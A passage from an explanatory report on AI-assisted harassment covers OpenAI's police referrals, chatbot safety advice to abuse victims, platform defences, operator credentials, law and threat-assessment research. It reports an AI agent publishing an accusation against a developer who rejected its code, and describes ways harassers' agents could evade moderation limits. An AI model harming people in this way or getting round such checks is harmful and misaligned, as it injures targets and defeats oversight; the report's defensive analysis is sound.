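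In the same letter, OpenAI wrote that it had begun improving its criteria "several months ago", and Global News asked exactly when. If the change came before the shooting, as that phrase suggests, OpenAI had a better rule in time but apparently didn't apply it to an account it had already banned. Whenever a company lowers its threshold, it could recheck the accounts it has already banned for violence, which must be a tiny number compared with all its users.

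OpenAI's referral of Zhou to the FBI led to his arrest. Zhou was a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida whose girlfriend of six months left him in March 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, he told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. He described waiting with flowers in the car park of her gym and shooting her if she rejected him.

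According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays USA Today's reporting, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of Zhou's messages to ChatGPT in May, without its replies. Deputies went to check on the woman. She had ended the relationship by telephone because she was afraid of his reaction. He had kept contacting her since, using numbers generated by various apps, and she had saved screenshots.

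IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026) reports that the analyst pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats and unlawful use of a communications device. He received eight years' probation and has to wear an electronic monitor for two years.

The referral probably helped because it added to evidence that already existed. The woman could have reported the calls and texts, but not a plan that Zhou had described only to ChatGPT. The police could compare that plan with what he was doing to her. They also had to treat the plan with some care, because Zhou had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, and his lawyer maintains that he owned no guns.

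OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, concludes that the referral "plausibly prevented harm". That conclusion is fair, but nobody can know what Zhou would have done. The delay is also worrying. If he made the threat in March, as Asia Business Daily reports, his deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the messages.

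OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for this figure. OpenAI has 900 million weekly users, so this is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. Outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or far too few without knowing how many accounts staff reviewed or what police found when they followed up. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027, which may help if they include this information.

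### Should the threshold be lower?

The best argument for reporting more people is that a company sees only the chats. A reviewer at OpenAI can't check police or gun records, as FTAC did in the mast case, and so may dismiss a message that would alarm anyone who had seen those records. A referral can also get a sick person treated.

The same arithmetic that makes detection hard counts against a lower threshold for referral. Suppose a company refers its 200 most worrying users and 20% of them are dangerous. That is 40 dangerous people and 160 harmless ones. If it refers 2,000 instead, the extra cases will be weaker, so suppose the share falls to 4%. The police now hear about 80 dangerous people and 1,920 harmless ones. The lower threshold has found another 40 dangerous people but added 1,760 harmless ones, or 44 for each extra dangerous person. These numbers are invented, but any company that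 works down a ranked list will face a trade-off of this kind.

Reporting users to the police also has a less visible drawback. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about the Zhou case, warns that people who fear monitoring may censor themselves, and those who most need help may hide that they need it. Therapists have long faced the same conflict between confidentiality and the duty to warn. If Zhou had known that OpenAI might call the FBI, he might have kept the plan to himself, and neither the chatbot nor the police could have intervened. Or he might have used a chatbot that doesn't report users. The title of Geist's article indicates that he would rather companies disclose more about how they handle such cases than report more users to the police.

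The harm from a mistaken referral depends on who receives it. Forty-four unnecessary visits from a nurse would do much less harm than forty-four from armed officers. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, describes discussions between OpenAI and the Canadian government about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decides whether to notify the police. This resembles FTAC's joint assessments, and it would let a company use a lower threshold for referral without sending every case to the police. It seems the most promising of these proposals, but such a unit would need many more staff than FTAC has if several AI companies sent it cases from a whole country.

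The law leaves most of these decisions to the companies. According to the Chinese article, the US Stored Communications Act lets a company voluntarily disclose a user's messages in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard. British Columbia is trying to establish a duty to warn, and in September 2026 it sued OpenAI in California over its failure to alert police to the Tumbler Ridge shooter. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province also complains that OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is separately contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents (paNOW, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

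Even a much lower threshold would do little about most harassment, because OpenAI's criteria concern violence. A man who has an agent write to his ex-wife's employer every day for a year may never threaten anyone, and a reviewer following the criteria would have no grounds to refer him.

### Can a target report a harasser?

Targets often know about the harassment long before the company does. They can write to OpenAI without a ChatGPT account, but Doe's experience gives little reason to rely on this. Doe says she received one sympathetic reply and nothing else.

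She also had an unusual advantage, because he had told her which chatbot he was using. Most targets have only the messages. They may not know whether AI wrote them, let alone which company's AI, and reporting to the wrong company achieves nothing.

In its February 2026 publication, OpenAI matched tweets and Telegram posts exactly to text that ChatGPT had generated for accounts under investigation. In principle, it could also start with a letter that a target has received and search for the account that produced it. This would fail if the harasser had reworded the letter or the company had deleted the conversation. But an exact match to a long letter would be strong evidence, much stronger than a detector result indicating that AI wrote it.

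Harassers would use a reporting channel too. A stalker could report his target as the stalker, attach invented messages and hope that she loses her account. So staff should treat a report as a reason to examine an account, not as proof. They should also avoid telling the person who filed the report what they find, since confirming that a particular woman has an account, or what she asks about, would give a stalker information he wants. They can still give everyone who files a report a case number, preserve the relevant logs in case a court asks for them, and say when the review is over, which Doe was not told while she waited.

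### How well chatbots advise targets

Targets also ask chatbots what to do. Specialist clinics can inspect a victim's phone and accounts, but Prakash and colleagues knew of only three in the United States. To see whether chatbots could make up for this shortage, they put questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots designed for victims of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

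Two researchers assessed the answers and found that 81% were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and that 60% left out an important safety warning. GPT-4o several times recommended a VPN to people worried about spyware on their phones, though a VPN hides internet traffic from outsiders and does nothing about spyware. GPT-4o also suggested changing passwords to prevent harassment on social media, but a new password doesn't stop strangers from posting.

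Ruth runs on Claude and Aimee on GPT, so the specialised chatbots are not independent of the general ones. The results might overstate how well all four perform, because the researchers instructed them to put the victim's safety first, which an ordinary user wouldn't think to do. On the other hand, each chatbot answered only once, and a real user can ask a follow-up question. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are now old models.

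The researchers then surveyed 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. Some found the answers far too long or hard to follow. Some worried that the advice ignored how an abuser might react. If a woman removes a tracker or locks a man out of her account, he will notice, and he may come round to find out why. Chatbot advice can be most dangerous in these situations, because someone can be hurt after following a technically correct answer.

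*AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (Mehrotra, 2026), an October article on the subject, advises people to get human help with spyware, tracking and shared accounts. It names the same four chatbots, so it is probably about the same study and shouldn't count as a second test.

Newer models do better on at least one problem. The study with the apology letter tested seven models in nine languages, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five often did, and refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. They were also more suspicious of a boyfriend who claimed to be protecting the woman than of one who said that an ex had cheated on him. They may also be less suspicious of a stalker who tells a sad story.

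Neither study shows how well a chatbot would advise the target of an AI agent. Prakash and colleagues list 28 means of abuse, including spyware, GPS trackers and shared phone plans, but not agents. Someone in Shambaugh's position would need to know how to save a page before it changes, whether a reply will provoke another post, and how to ask a host to preserve its records. If a chatbot gave the standard advice to block the sender and change passwords, the accusation would stay online and the agent would keep running.

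## What platforms can do: limits on contact, operator identification and complaint handling

Blocking can fail when a harasser uses many accounts, because the target has to block each one separately and the site's operators may never notice that they are all writing to the same person. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog claimed to have deleted a whole social media page because a stalker had programmed 300 bots with the commenter's personal information and set them to send insults, though nobody has verified the story.

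### Counting by target

Moderation systems usually judge one post or one account at a time. Most research on detecting harassment does the same, according to *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025). But often no single message in a stalking campaign looks serious.

Suppose a site lets each account send ten messages a day to people who don't follow it. A man's agent runs 40 accounts, and each sends the same woman eight messages a day:

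40 × 8 = 320 messages a day

None of the accounts has reached its limit. A moderator who opened one message might read "Why did you lie about him?", which probably breaks no rule. But if the site counted all the messages the woman receives from strangers, it would find that they have risen from her usual two a day to 320.

A site can count messages without reading them, so this intrudes little on privacy and works even if the messages are encrypted. The count doesn't prove harassment, because someone who has just won a marathon or made a joke that offended thousands of people might also get 320 messages. Those messages usually come from hundreds of people writing once each, but an operator with enough accounts could imitate that pattern. The count is therefore a better reason to protect the recipient than to punish the senders. If the site offers to put strangers' messages in a separate folder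 for a week and they turn out to be congratulations, the recipient only reads them late.

The number of messages that triggers the alarm should depend on what is normal for the recipient, since an MP may get hundreds on an ordinary day. An operator could exploit this by starting with three messages a day and raising the daily number by one each week, so that the site's estimate of the recipient's normal level rises too. A fixed upper limit, which the recipient could change, would prevent that.

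Counting also works badly when the harassment is spread across several sites. If the 40 accounts are split evenly among eight sites, each site can count only five accounts and 40 messages a day, and none can count the letters to her employer. Companies could pool their counts, but they would then be sharing a list of people who are being harassed.

### Limits on first contact

A site can also limit what a stranger may send before the recipient replies. In 2023, Instagram began limiting strangers to one text message until the recipient accepts their request. Under this rule, the 40 accounts could send the woman 40 messages in total. To keep up 320 a day, the man would need 320 new accounts every day, or 9,600 a month.

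The rule hardly restricts most people, because a journalist or a long-lost cousin can usually explain in one message why they are writing. But a threat can fit in one message, and the rule does nothing about posts about the target that aren't addressed to her. Nobody seems to have tested the rule's effect on stalkers.

Code-hosting sites have recently introduced similar limits for a different reason. On 13 February 2026, the day after Shambaugh published his account, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that maintainers could turn off pull requests (proposed code changes) or accept them only from approved collaborators. The change was probably not a response to his case, since the announcement doesn't mention him and a developer quoted in Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026)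 pointed to years-old requests for such a setting.

In June GitHub let projects cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and then let them restrict who can report problems. Requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's cap. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that contributions had become much quicker to create but no quicker to review. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. The evidence that the cap helps is praise from three maintainers GitHub chose to quote. One of them works on OpenClaw, the software that ran Shambaugh's attacker, and says the project gets so many requests that it had to build its own bots to fight spam.

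The cap would not have protected Shambaugh, because the agent sent matplotlib only one request before it attacked him. Accepting requests only from collaborators would have blocked that request and might have prevented the quarrel, but it would also have blocked the newcomers he had set the task aside for. The agent could still have posted a link to its accusation in a comment, because the setting leaves comments open.

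An older GitHub feature does restrict comments. According to GitHub's *Introducing temporary interaction limits*, the limits were meant to give people time to cool down and expired after 24 hours. That might work on an angry developer, but an agent can wait a day and try again. None of these settings affects what an agent publishes on a blog elsewhere.

One developer called the February settings "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) because they shut out new members, and suggested that GitHub detect and block requests from agents instead. Some projects have gone further than GitHub's caps. heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* reports that Ghostty now takes pull requests by invitation only. GitHub plans to exempt people automatically based on criteria such as an old account or an accepted contribution. An agent can acquire both by waiting and doing some useful work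 first.

### Blocking and returning accounts

A blocked agent can open another account. Some sites therefore let a block cover other accounts that seem to belong to the same person, using clues such as a shared device or phone number. Sites could also check whom a new account contacts first. If a site banned a woman's harasser last week and a new account now writes to her before anyone else, the site should hold the message and review the account. An old school friend who has just joined might also write to her first, so holding the message makes more sense than banning the account.

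An operator can get around this by waiting a month before using each new account and having it follow a few musicians first, but then replacing an account also takes a month.

Shared block lists let one person's block protect others. On the social network Bluesky, users can subscribe to a list that someone else maintains. Such a list would help against an incompetent stalker whose agent is writing to fifty women, because the first few to block the agent could protect the rest. The list is useless against accounts created to pursue one person. A harasser might also get his target added to a popular list, so the maintainer should ask for evidence and hear appeals.

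Moving messages to a separate folder without notifying the sender has an advantage over blocking, because the agent receives no signal that it needs a new account. But somebody still has to read the folder, in case a message mentions the target's new address or describes a visit to her home. Sites could let her give a friend or a police officer access, which would spare her the reading and preserve the evidence.

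### Reading private messages

Software that analyzes the content of messages can supplement a count of them. Lu and colleagues used Instagram messages donated by 26 teenagers, some at risk of suicide. A language model classified each message as harassment or not, using the 50 messages before it as context. A second pass with more cautious instructions then checked each message classified as harassment.

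The teenagers had received 7,525 messages, of which human raters had labelled 40 as harassment. The system caught 24 of these but wrongly flagged 109 others, so only 18% of the messages it flagged were harassment. A standard toxicity detector did worse, catching 13 and wrongly flagging 135. The system would probably do less well on new messages, because the researchers had refined its instructions using the same labelled set. The labels are also unreliable. Two raters agreed on 97.2% of messages, but mainly because nearly all were harmless, and kappa (agreement beyond chance) was only 0.112.

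The system flagged 60% of harassing messages and about 1.5% of the rest, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of about 41. That is strong evidence, but there was so little harassment that most flags were wrong anyway. Suppose a site ran the software only on sudden floods of messages that it had found by counting, and that one message in five in such a flood was harassing. The prior odds would be 1 to 4:

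1/4 × 41 = 41/4

A flagged message would then have a 91% chance of being harassment. This assumes the software makes errors at the same rate on a flood of messages as on teenagers' everyday chat, which nobody has checked.

A bigger problem is that the software analyzes only one conversation at a time. Harassment from 40 accounts produces 40 short conversations, which the software would have to compare. It also tended to miss hostility that was indirect or had no obvious target. An agent can easily keep its messages polite, and politeness was common among the people who showed up to see members of Congress.

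Lu and colleagues also had a model write replies to 100 harassing messages. Three evaluators judged the model's replies more helpful than the teenagers' own about 80% of the time, though less natural. Nobody sent the replies, so the result doesn't show whether they would have stopped anyone. Any reply, however well worded, may encourage a stalker who wants a relationship.

### Handling mass reports

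Harassers can also turn a site's rules against the target by filing false reports. Suppose a site automatically suspends any account that receives 100 reports in a day. An agent with 40 accounts could trigger a suspension by filing three reports from each. If the site counted the accounts filing reports instead of the reports themselves, the agent would need 100 accounts.

A moderator can usually tell whether a post breaks a rule by reading it once, however many reports it has attracted. So a large number of reports should move a case up the queue, but a person should decide before the site suspends anyone. That person also needs to see what came before the post, in case the harassers provoked it, as the Chinese operators said they had done with Hui Bo.

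Real threats may stay up while moderators review reports. In the most serious categories of report, a site could temporarily hide the post but leave the account open, so that the accused person can explain and appeal. It could also give less weight to reports from people whose earlier reports proved groundless. An agent could get around that by first building a good record, for example by reporting obvious spam for a few weeks.

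### Labels and checks for humans

All these defences would work better if a site knew that 40 accounts belonged to one person. Reddit announced a partial step on 25 March 2026. It would label permitted bots "[APP]" and ask accounts that behave like bots to use a passkey or Face ID to confirm that a human is present, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit chief executive Steve Huffman wrote that the aim was to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is" (Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026)).

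The label helps readers recognise bots whose operators ask for it, but a harasser won't. The human check is more of an obstacle because an operator has to use his phone for every account that Reddit questions, but he is human, so he will pass. One phone can hold passkeys for many accounts, so passing the check 40 times doesn't prove that 40 different people run the accounts. Reddit also lets people post AI-written text, which is reasonable but means that an operator can pass the check and then paste in text his agent wrote.

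*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a more direct way to deal with the 40 accounts. An issuer would check that someone is a real person, for example by meeting them or examining a document, and give them a digital credential that doesn't reveal their name to the sites where they use it. The paper argues that AI could not forge these credentials and that people would find it hard to collect many of them, so sites could set limits per credential.

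In the example above, the ten-message limit would then apply to the man rather than to each of his accounts, and the woman would get at most ten messages a day instead of 320. He might still borrow or buy other people's credentials. Someone without papers or a trustworthy issuer nearby might be unable to get a credential.

### Tying an agent to its operator

Beyond proof that a human exists, Shambaugh wants rules on AI identification, ownership traceability and operator liability, and a duty on platforms to enforce them. He thinks people stay honest partly because others can hold a bad reputation against them, and an untraceable agent has no reputation to lose. The case for tracing the operator is much the same whether the agent attacked him without an order (which he thinks is 75% likely), the operator directed it (20%) or a person was posing as an agent (5%).

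GitHub's rules already do part of this. The terms that took effect in April 2026 don't allow bots to register accounts. A person may set up one free "machine account" for automated work and is responsible for what it does. But free users don't have to give their real name, so GitHub may have little more than an email address and often has no way to find the person responsible.

Several proposals would have agents carry proof of who is responsible for them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a digital authorisation that lets a site verify that it is dealing with an agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), the owner signs a credential that works for one agent for a set period, and can cancel it early. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that if an agent signs each action, investigators can trace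 the signatures to a person even when it is unclear whether the same agent was running throughout.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire and that an agent can't transfer. It also advises organisations to decide what happens when an agent keeps running after the session in which someone authorised it has ended.

Expiring credentials may be more useful against harassment than tracing. If a credential lapsed after seven days, a man who had set up an agent in anger would have to approve the campaign again, perhaps in a calmer mood. This wouldn't stop a determined man, but his weekly renewals would give an assessor good evidence that he knew what his agent was doing.

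These are mostly designs on paper, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. *AI Identity* (2026) also points out that when one agent passes work to another, no existing method proves who authorised an action three or four steps down the chain.

A harasser can also leave out the credential and have the agent log in through an ordinary account, passing for a person. Many small blog hosts would never check. Credentials for agents would therefore work only on sites that also check whether uncredentialed accounts belong to humans, so the rule would affect human users too.

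### The case for anonymity

Privacy Guides' *Real Name Policies* (2025) points out that victims of stalking and domestic violence often use pseudonyms to protect themselves, as do activists and journalists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes a similar case for whistleblowers and for young people who have not come out as gay or transgender. In a post responding to proposals for ID checks on social media, EFF attributes them to a belief that people behave better under their real names.

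That belief doesn't fit stalking well. Most of the women in these cases know who is harassing them, and Doe's ex-boyfriend signed his emails. She would have learned nothing new from a real-name rule, but it could have helped him find any account she opened to get away from him.

A database that links names to accounts would be dangerous even if the public never saw it, because a stalker may work for the company, know someone in the police or buy a leaked copy. The Intercept (2026), arguing against age checks, warns that collecting identity documents permanently links people's offline identities with their online behaviour, whether the site or a contractor stores the data. For a dissident, the danger is the government, and Democracy Without Borders' *It's the end of internet anonymity as we know it* (2026) uses Turkey as its example of the threat from online identity checks.

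Shambaugh's conduct suggests that an operator can be traceable without being named in public. He found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. For accounts that run agents, an issuer could hold the operator's name and release it only under a court order. People who type their own posts would at most have to show that they are human.

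This seems the best available option, but it has drawbacks. A dissident may need an agent to keep publishing while in hiding, and a court in an authoritarian country will sign whatever order the government wants. Proof of humanity also gives power to whoever issues it. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, which favours the idea, describes it as "constitutional infrastructure" that will shape who can speak online.

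Identifying operators also helps only when nobody knows who the operator is. When the operator is a former partner, limits on contact would probably help more than any identity scheme.

### What the law requires

Platforms in the United States now have a firm removal duty, but only for intimate images. Under the Take It Down Act, a site must remove an intimate photo or video, along with any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The duty also covers images made or altered with AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the act on 19 May 2026, with a possible penalty of $53,088 per violation (FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026)). It has also warned 12 "nudify" sites to comply (JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026)).

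An agent could exploit the words "known identical copies" by generating a slightly different fake each time. If the platform takes the full 48 hours to remove each version and the agent posts a new one an hour later, a fake is visible for 48 of every 49 hours, or 98% of the time. The FTC has advised companies to use hashing, which turns an image into a short code so that software can recognise repeat uploads (National Law Review (2026)). Some kinds of hashing also recognise slightly altered copies, but a completely new fake would get through.

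The act doesn't cover false text. It would apply to the AI-made intimate images of Paris Shears, but not to the post about Shambaugh, the scored reports about Doe or forty invented complaints about a teacher. American law generally doesn't require hosts to remove such text either. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects most platforms from liability for what their users write, so the host of a defamatory blog can usually leave it up.

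The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, covers more kinds of content but sets no 48-hour deadline. Hosting companies must let anyone report content that they believe is illegal and must decide in a timely way. EU and national law determine what is illegal, so false text can qualify where it amounts to defamation or harassment.

The act also includes some of the protections against mass reporting described above. A platform must give reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account, and it must offer an appeal that isn't decided by software alone. After a warning, it must stop processing reports from people who frequently file obviously baseless ones. Small companies are exempt from the rules on appeals and baseless reports, and an agent can easily publish on a small company's site.

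Britain's Online Safety Act treats stalking and harassment as priority offences. Since March 2025, platforms have had to take steps to prevent them and to remove such content swiftly once they know about it. The largest services will also have to let adults verify their identity and let users filter out people who haven't. Both tools are optional for users, so a woman harassed by 40 unverified accounts could filter them all out and keep her own pseudonym. She would also lose messages from other unverified people who need pseudonyms, including other women being harassed.

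Under the British act, a platform judging whether a bot's post is illegal must consider the state of mind of the person who can be assumed to control the bot. That works well if the operator ordered the post. But the offence of sending false communications requires the sender to know that the message is false. The operator in Shambaugh's case claimed not to have read the post before it went up, and someone who hasn't read a post may not know that it is false. Ordinary defamation is a matter for the civil courts in England, so the act's removal duties don't cover it.

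### Correcting search results and AI answers

When a host won't remove an accusation, the target can try to make it harder to find. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that a search engine must remove a page from results for a person's name if the person shows that its claims about them are manifestly inaccurate. They don't need to win a case against the publisher first, which matters if the publisher is an agent with an unknown owner. The page stays online and can still appear in other searches.

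AI companies could offer a similar route for chatbot answers. The target would submit the page and the evidence against it. The company would check both and, if the complaint held up, stop the model from relying on the page when someone asks about that person. People facing true accusations would also use this process, and an agent could file hundreds of requests for them. Reviewers would need to check whether an independent source supports the accusation, and keep accurate reporting available even if its subject objects to it.

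Platforms can address part of the problem without deciding whether an accusation is true. If the accusation comes from a single anonymous blog, a chatbot that repeats it could say so and link to any reply. An employer who reads "an AI agent's blog accused him of prejudice after he rejected its code" is much less likely to be misled than one who reads that colleagues have raised concerns.

For the same reason, a target may not want everything deleted. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but asked GitHub to keep the agent's account to preserve a public record of what had happened.

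## What police, courts and mental health services can do about the person responsible

Blocking a harasser's messages leaves him free to send more by another route. Threat assessors prefer to deal with the person, because they expect a fixated person to carry on until he gets treatment or a court restrains him. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with better blocking. Most of the evidence for it concerns people who pursued royalty and politicians, years before AI agents existed.

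### FTAC's results

FTAC reported on the first 100 consecutive cases that its staff rated moderate or high concern. In 86 of these cases, the person had a psychotic illness. After FTAC contacted local services, hospitals admitted 57 people, 53 of them under compulsory powers, and community psychiatric teams took on another 26. Two cases ended in arrest and prosecution. By the end of the first year, staff had reduced 80 cases to low concern. In 94 cases, the behaviour that led to the referral had stopped, according to Garratt and James.

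These figures are impressive, but FTAC had no comparison group of similar people it left alone. That matters because the unit tends to hear about people when they are at their worst. Suppose a man writes 24 letters in a bad year and none in a good one, and each year is equally likely to be good or bad. If FTAC takes him on after a bad year, he will write an average of 12 letters the next year, half as many as before, even if nobody intervenes.

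The fall in concern is weaker evidence than the end of the behaviour, because the unit that arranged the treatment also rated its success, and a man on a locked ward can be of low concern even if he is as fixated as ever. Cases that began as high concern were also less likely to reach low concern (11 of 21) than those that began as moderate (69 of 79).

A later evaluation by two FTAC psychiatrists, *Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment* (2016), used police and health records to compare the behaviour of people in 100 consecutive cases before and after FTAC intervened, over one year and over two. After the intervention, fewer people sent worrying messages or made approaches, there were fewer such incidents, and police dealt with these people less often. Most of the results held whether or not the person had been compulsorily admitted to hospital, so compulsory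 admission doesn't explain all of the improvement. But comparing people with their own past can't rule out that some came to FTAC's attention in a bad year and would have improved anyway.

FTAC often contributed information rather than treatment. James and colleagues report that psychiatric services had already treated 81 of the first 100 people, and that 49 were still nominally under a community team. Those teams often didn't know what their patients were sending, or thought it harmless. One man had been sending short anonymous threats to a senior police officer and the royal family for a year. FTAC had the next letters delivered to it unopened and sent them for fingerprint analysis, which identified him. His local mental health team tightened his treatment, he apologised, and the letters stopped.

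An email from an AI agent carries no physical evidence of who operates it, so none of these measures can begin until someone identifies that person. The results may also depend on English law, which allows compulsory admission for the sake of a person's own health, while many other places require evidence that the person is dangerous. Even a commitment order can fail in practice, as it did with Doe's ex-boyfriend.

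Units elsewhere see many of the same illnesses. *Public Figure Fixation* (Pathé, Lowry and colleagues, 2016) examined 400 consecutive referrals to the Queensland centre and found a high proportion of delusional disorders, in which a person holds a persistent false belief but may otherwise function fairly normally. A psychiatrist at New Zealand's national centre writes in *Liberty or life* that half of its more than 700 referrals clearly had a psychotic illness. FTAC's figure is much higher, at 86%, probably in part because it left out low-concern cases. Neither account shows how well treatment worked.

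Delusional disorders are particularly relevant to AI-driven harassment because someone with a single delusion could set up an agent and keep it running, while a person whose thinking is disorganised might struggle to. James and colleagues warn that people with delusional disorders don't behave oddly enough for police to notice that they are ill, and overstretched health services find them easy to turn away.

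### The dispute over mental illness

American threat assessors long gave mental illness much less weight than FTAC does. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, who ran the Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study, argued in 1999 that assessors should focus on whether someone is moving towards an attack rather than on a diagnosis. James and colleagues reply that people may have misread that study. In it, 61% of the attackers and near-attackers had a history of psychiatric problems and 43% had a history of delusional ideas, whereas about 0.4% of the general population has a psychotic illness at any one time. James and colleagues also think people without clinical training confused mental illness with the much narrower legal test of insanity.

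The likelihood ratio helps explain how both sides can look at the same figures and disagree. Delusional ideas were roughly 100 times as common among the attackers as in the general public. But an assessor has to distinguish attackers from the other people in the files, and 83% of the people in the royal files showed signs of serious mental illness. If 61% of attackers and 83% of other cases are ill, the ratio is about 0.7, so illness doesn't help pick out the attackers. The two studies come from different countries and define illness differently, so the exact ratio means little.

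Among the 23 attacks on European politicians, however, psychosis was associated with death and serious injury, and Gill and colleagues found more mental disorder in people who approached than in people who only wrote. The case for psychiatry at FTAC would hold even if mental illness didn't predict who will attack, because if most of the people in the files are ill, treatment can help most of them, including the many who would never have attacked anyone.

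For the same reason, psychiatry can help with harassment by an AI agent only when the agent's operator is mentally ill. A psychiatrist has nothing to treat in an operator who is merely vindictive or who forgot to switch the agent off.

### Former partners, colleagues and strangers

According to the House of Commons Library's *Stalking protection orders*, 45% of people who contact a British stalking helpline are being pursued by a former partner, and another third knew their stalker in some other way. FTAC's public figure work excludes former partners because their pursuit is unrelated to the target's public role.

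*Targeting fixated individuals to prevent intimate partner homicide* (Cubitt, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a trial of a similar centre for domestic violence in Australia. It cites research in which roughly one in three people who killed a partner had shown signs of fixation. Of those fixated killers, 42% had mental health issues. In FTAC's first 100 cases, about twice that proportion had psychosis, a much narrower category. The fixated killers also typically functioned normally in public. A centre for such cases would therefore have to rely more on police monitoring and help for the target than on hospital beds.

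The proposal would let domestic violence services, lawyers and mental health staff refer people to the centre. The criteria would include recent separation, stalking and custody disputes. This would give private individuals a route to specialists that MPs already have through their offices. But the centre is meant to prevent homicide, so a harassment campaign without threats might never meet its threshold.

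Results from public figure cases probably apply best to colleagues, neighbours and online acquaintances who have a delusion about the target. An antipsychotic drug should act on a delusion about a private individual much as it does on one about a public figure, although the similar risk factors that James and colleagues reported for the two groups don't prove that the same treatment works. When the person responsible is a stranger online, the difficulty is identifying him.

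### Does treatment stop stalkers?

Many stalkers carry on after a court has dealt with them. Rosenfeld (2003), in *Recidivism in stalking and obsessional harassment*, followed 148 offenders whom courts had sent for a mental health evaluation. Over follow-up periods of two and a half to 13 years, 49% reoffended, four in five of them within the first year. Personality disorder was the strongest predictor, especially when combined with a history of substance abuse. Offenders with a delusional disorder were less likely to reoffend, which surprised Rosenfeld.

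That may not contradict the 2009 finding that stalkers with a psychosis persist longer, because the two studies measured different things. A deluded man may pursue someone for years if nobody intervenes, then stop once a court sends him for treatment. This explanation would fit FTAC's results, though Rosenfeld's study didn't test it.

The evidence for talking therapy is weaker than its advocates suggest. *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for the Treatment of Stalking Offenders* (Rosenfeld, Galietta and colleagues, 2007) describes a pilot of a therapy that teaches people to tolerate distress and control their impulses. None of the 14 people who completed it stalked anyone again during the follow-up, compared with 26.7% of those who dropped out. But people who finish therapy may be the ones who would have stopped anyway.

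Palo Alto University's *Adapting DBT for Stalking Offenders* describes the randomized trial that the same researchers ran next. They assigned 109 offenders to the therapy or to anger management and followed them for a year. The two groups reoffended at similar rates. People who completed treatment did no better than people who didn't, which undermines the main result of the pilot.

Both groups reoffended less than untreated offenders in earlier studies, and the summary concludes that effective treatment can reduce stalking. The trial can't show that treatment reduces stalking, because everyone in it was offered one of the two treatments. Past rates are also an unreliable comparison. Rosenfeld's 49% covers up to 13 years, and only about 39% of the offenders had reoffended within one year, the length of the trial, but *An Examination of Predictive Validity and Change in Risk Factors for Stalking*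 cites one-year rates of 50% to 60% or more in some groups.

*Efficacy of treatment approaches for stalking offenders* (2024) reviewed ten studies with 661 participants, only 14 of them women, and concluded that psychotherapy reduces reoffending whichever kind is used. Regular contact with a well-trained therapist may matter more than the method, but the methods would also produce similar results if none of them worked. Britain published national standards for stalking interventions in July 2026, according to the Home Office's written answer to Parliament, *Stalking*, but a trial with an untreated or waiting-list group would be more informative.

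### Protection orders

A court can also order someone to stay away from the target and impose a criminal penalty if he doesn't. Dadig ignored two such orders, and research suggests stalkers are unusually likely to ignore them. *Protection orders for domestic violence*, a systematic review, found a small but significant reduction in violence. *The Effectiveness of Protection Orders in Reducing Recidivism in Domestic Violence* (2019) combined 25 studies, most of them at high risk of bias. People broke orders less often if police had also arrested them, and if they weren't stalking the victim. Victims reported more violations than police recorded.

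Since 2020, courts in England and Wales have been able to impose stalking protection orders. These can forbid conduct or require it, such as attending a treatment programme, and breaching one carries up to five years in prison. According to the Home Office's *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026), courts have been able to impose these orders without a police application since 26 November 2026, even after an acquittal. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), confirms that the judge needs to be persuaded only on the balance of probability. This could be useful against an operator who blames his software, because a court might restrain him even if prosecutors couldn't prove what he intended.

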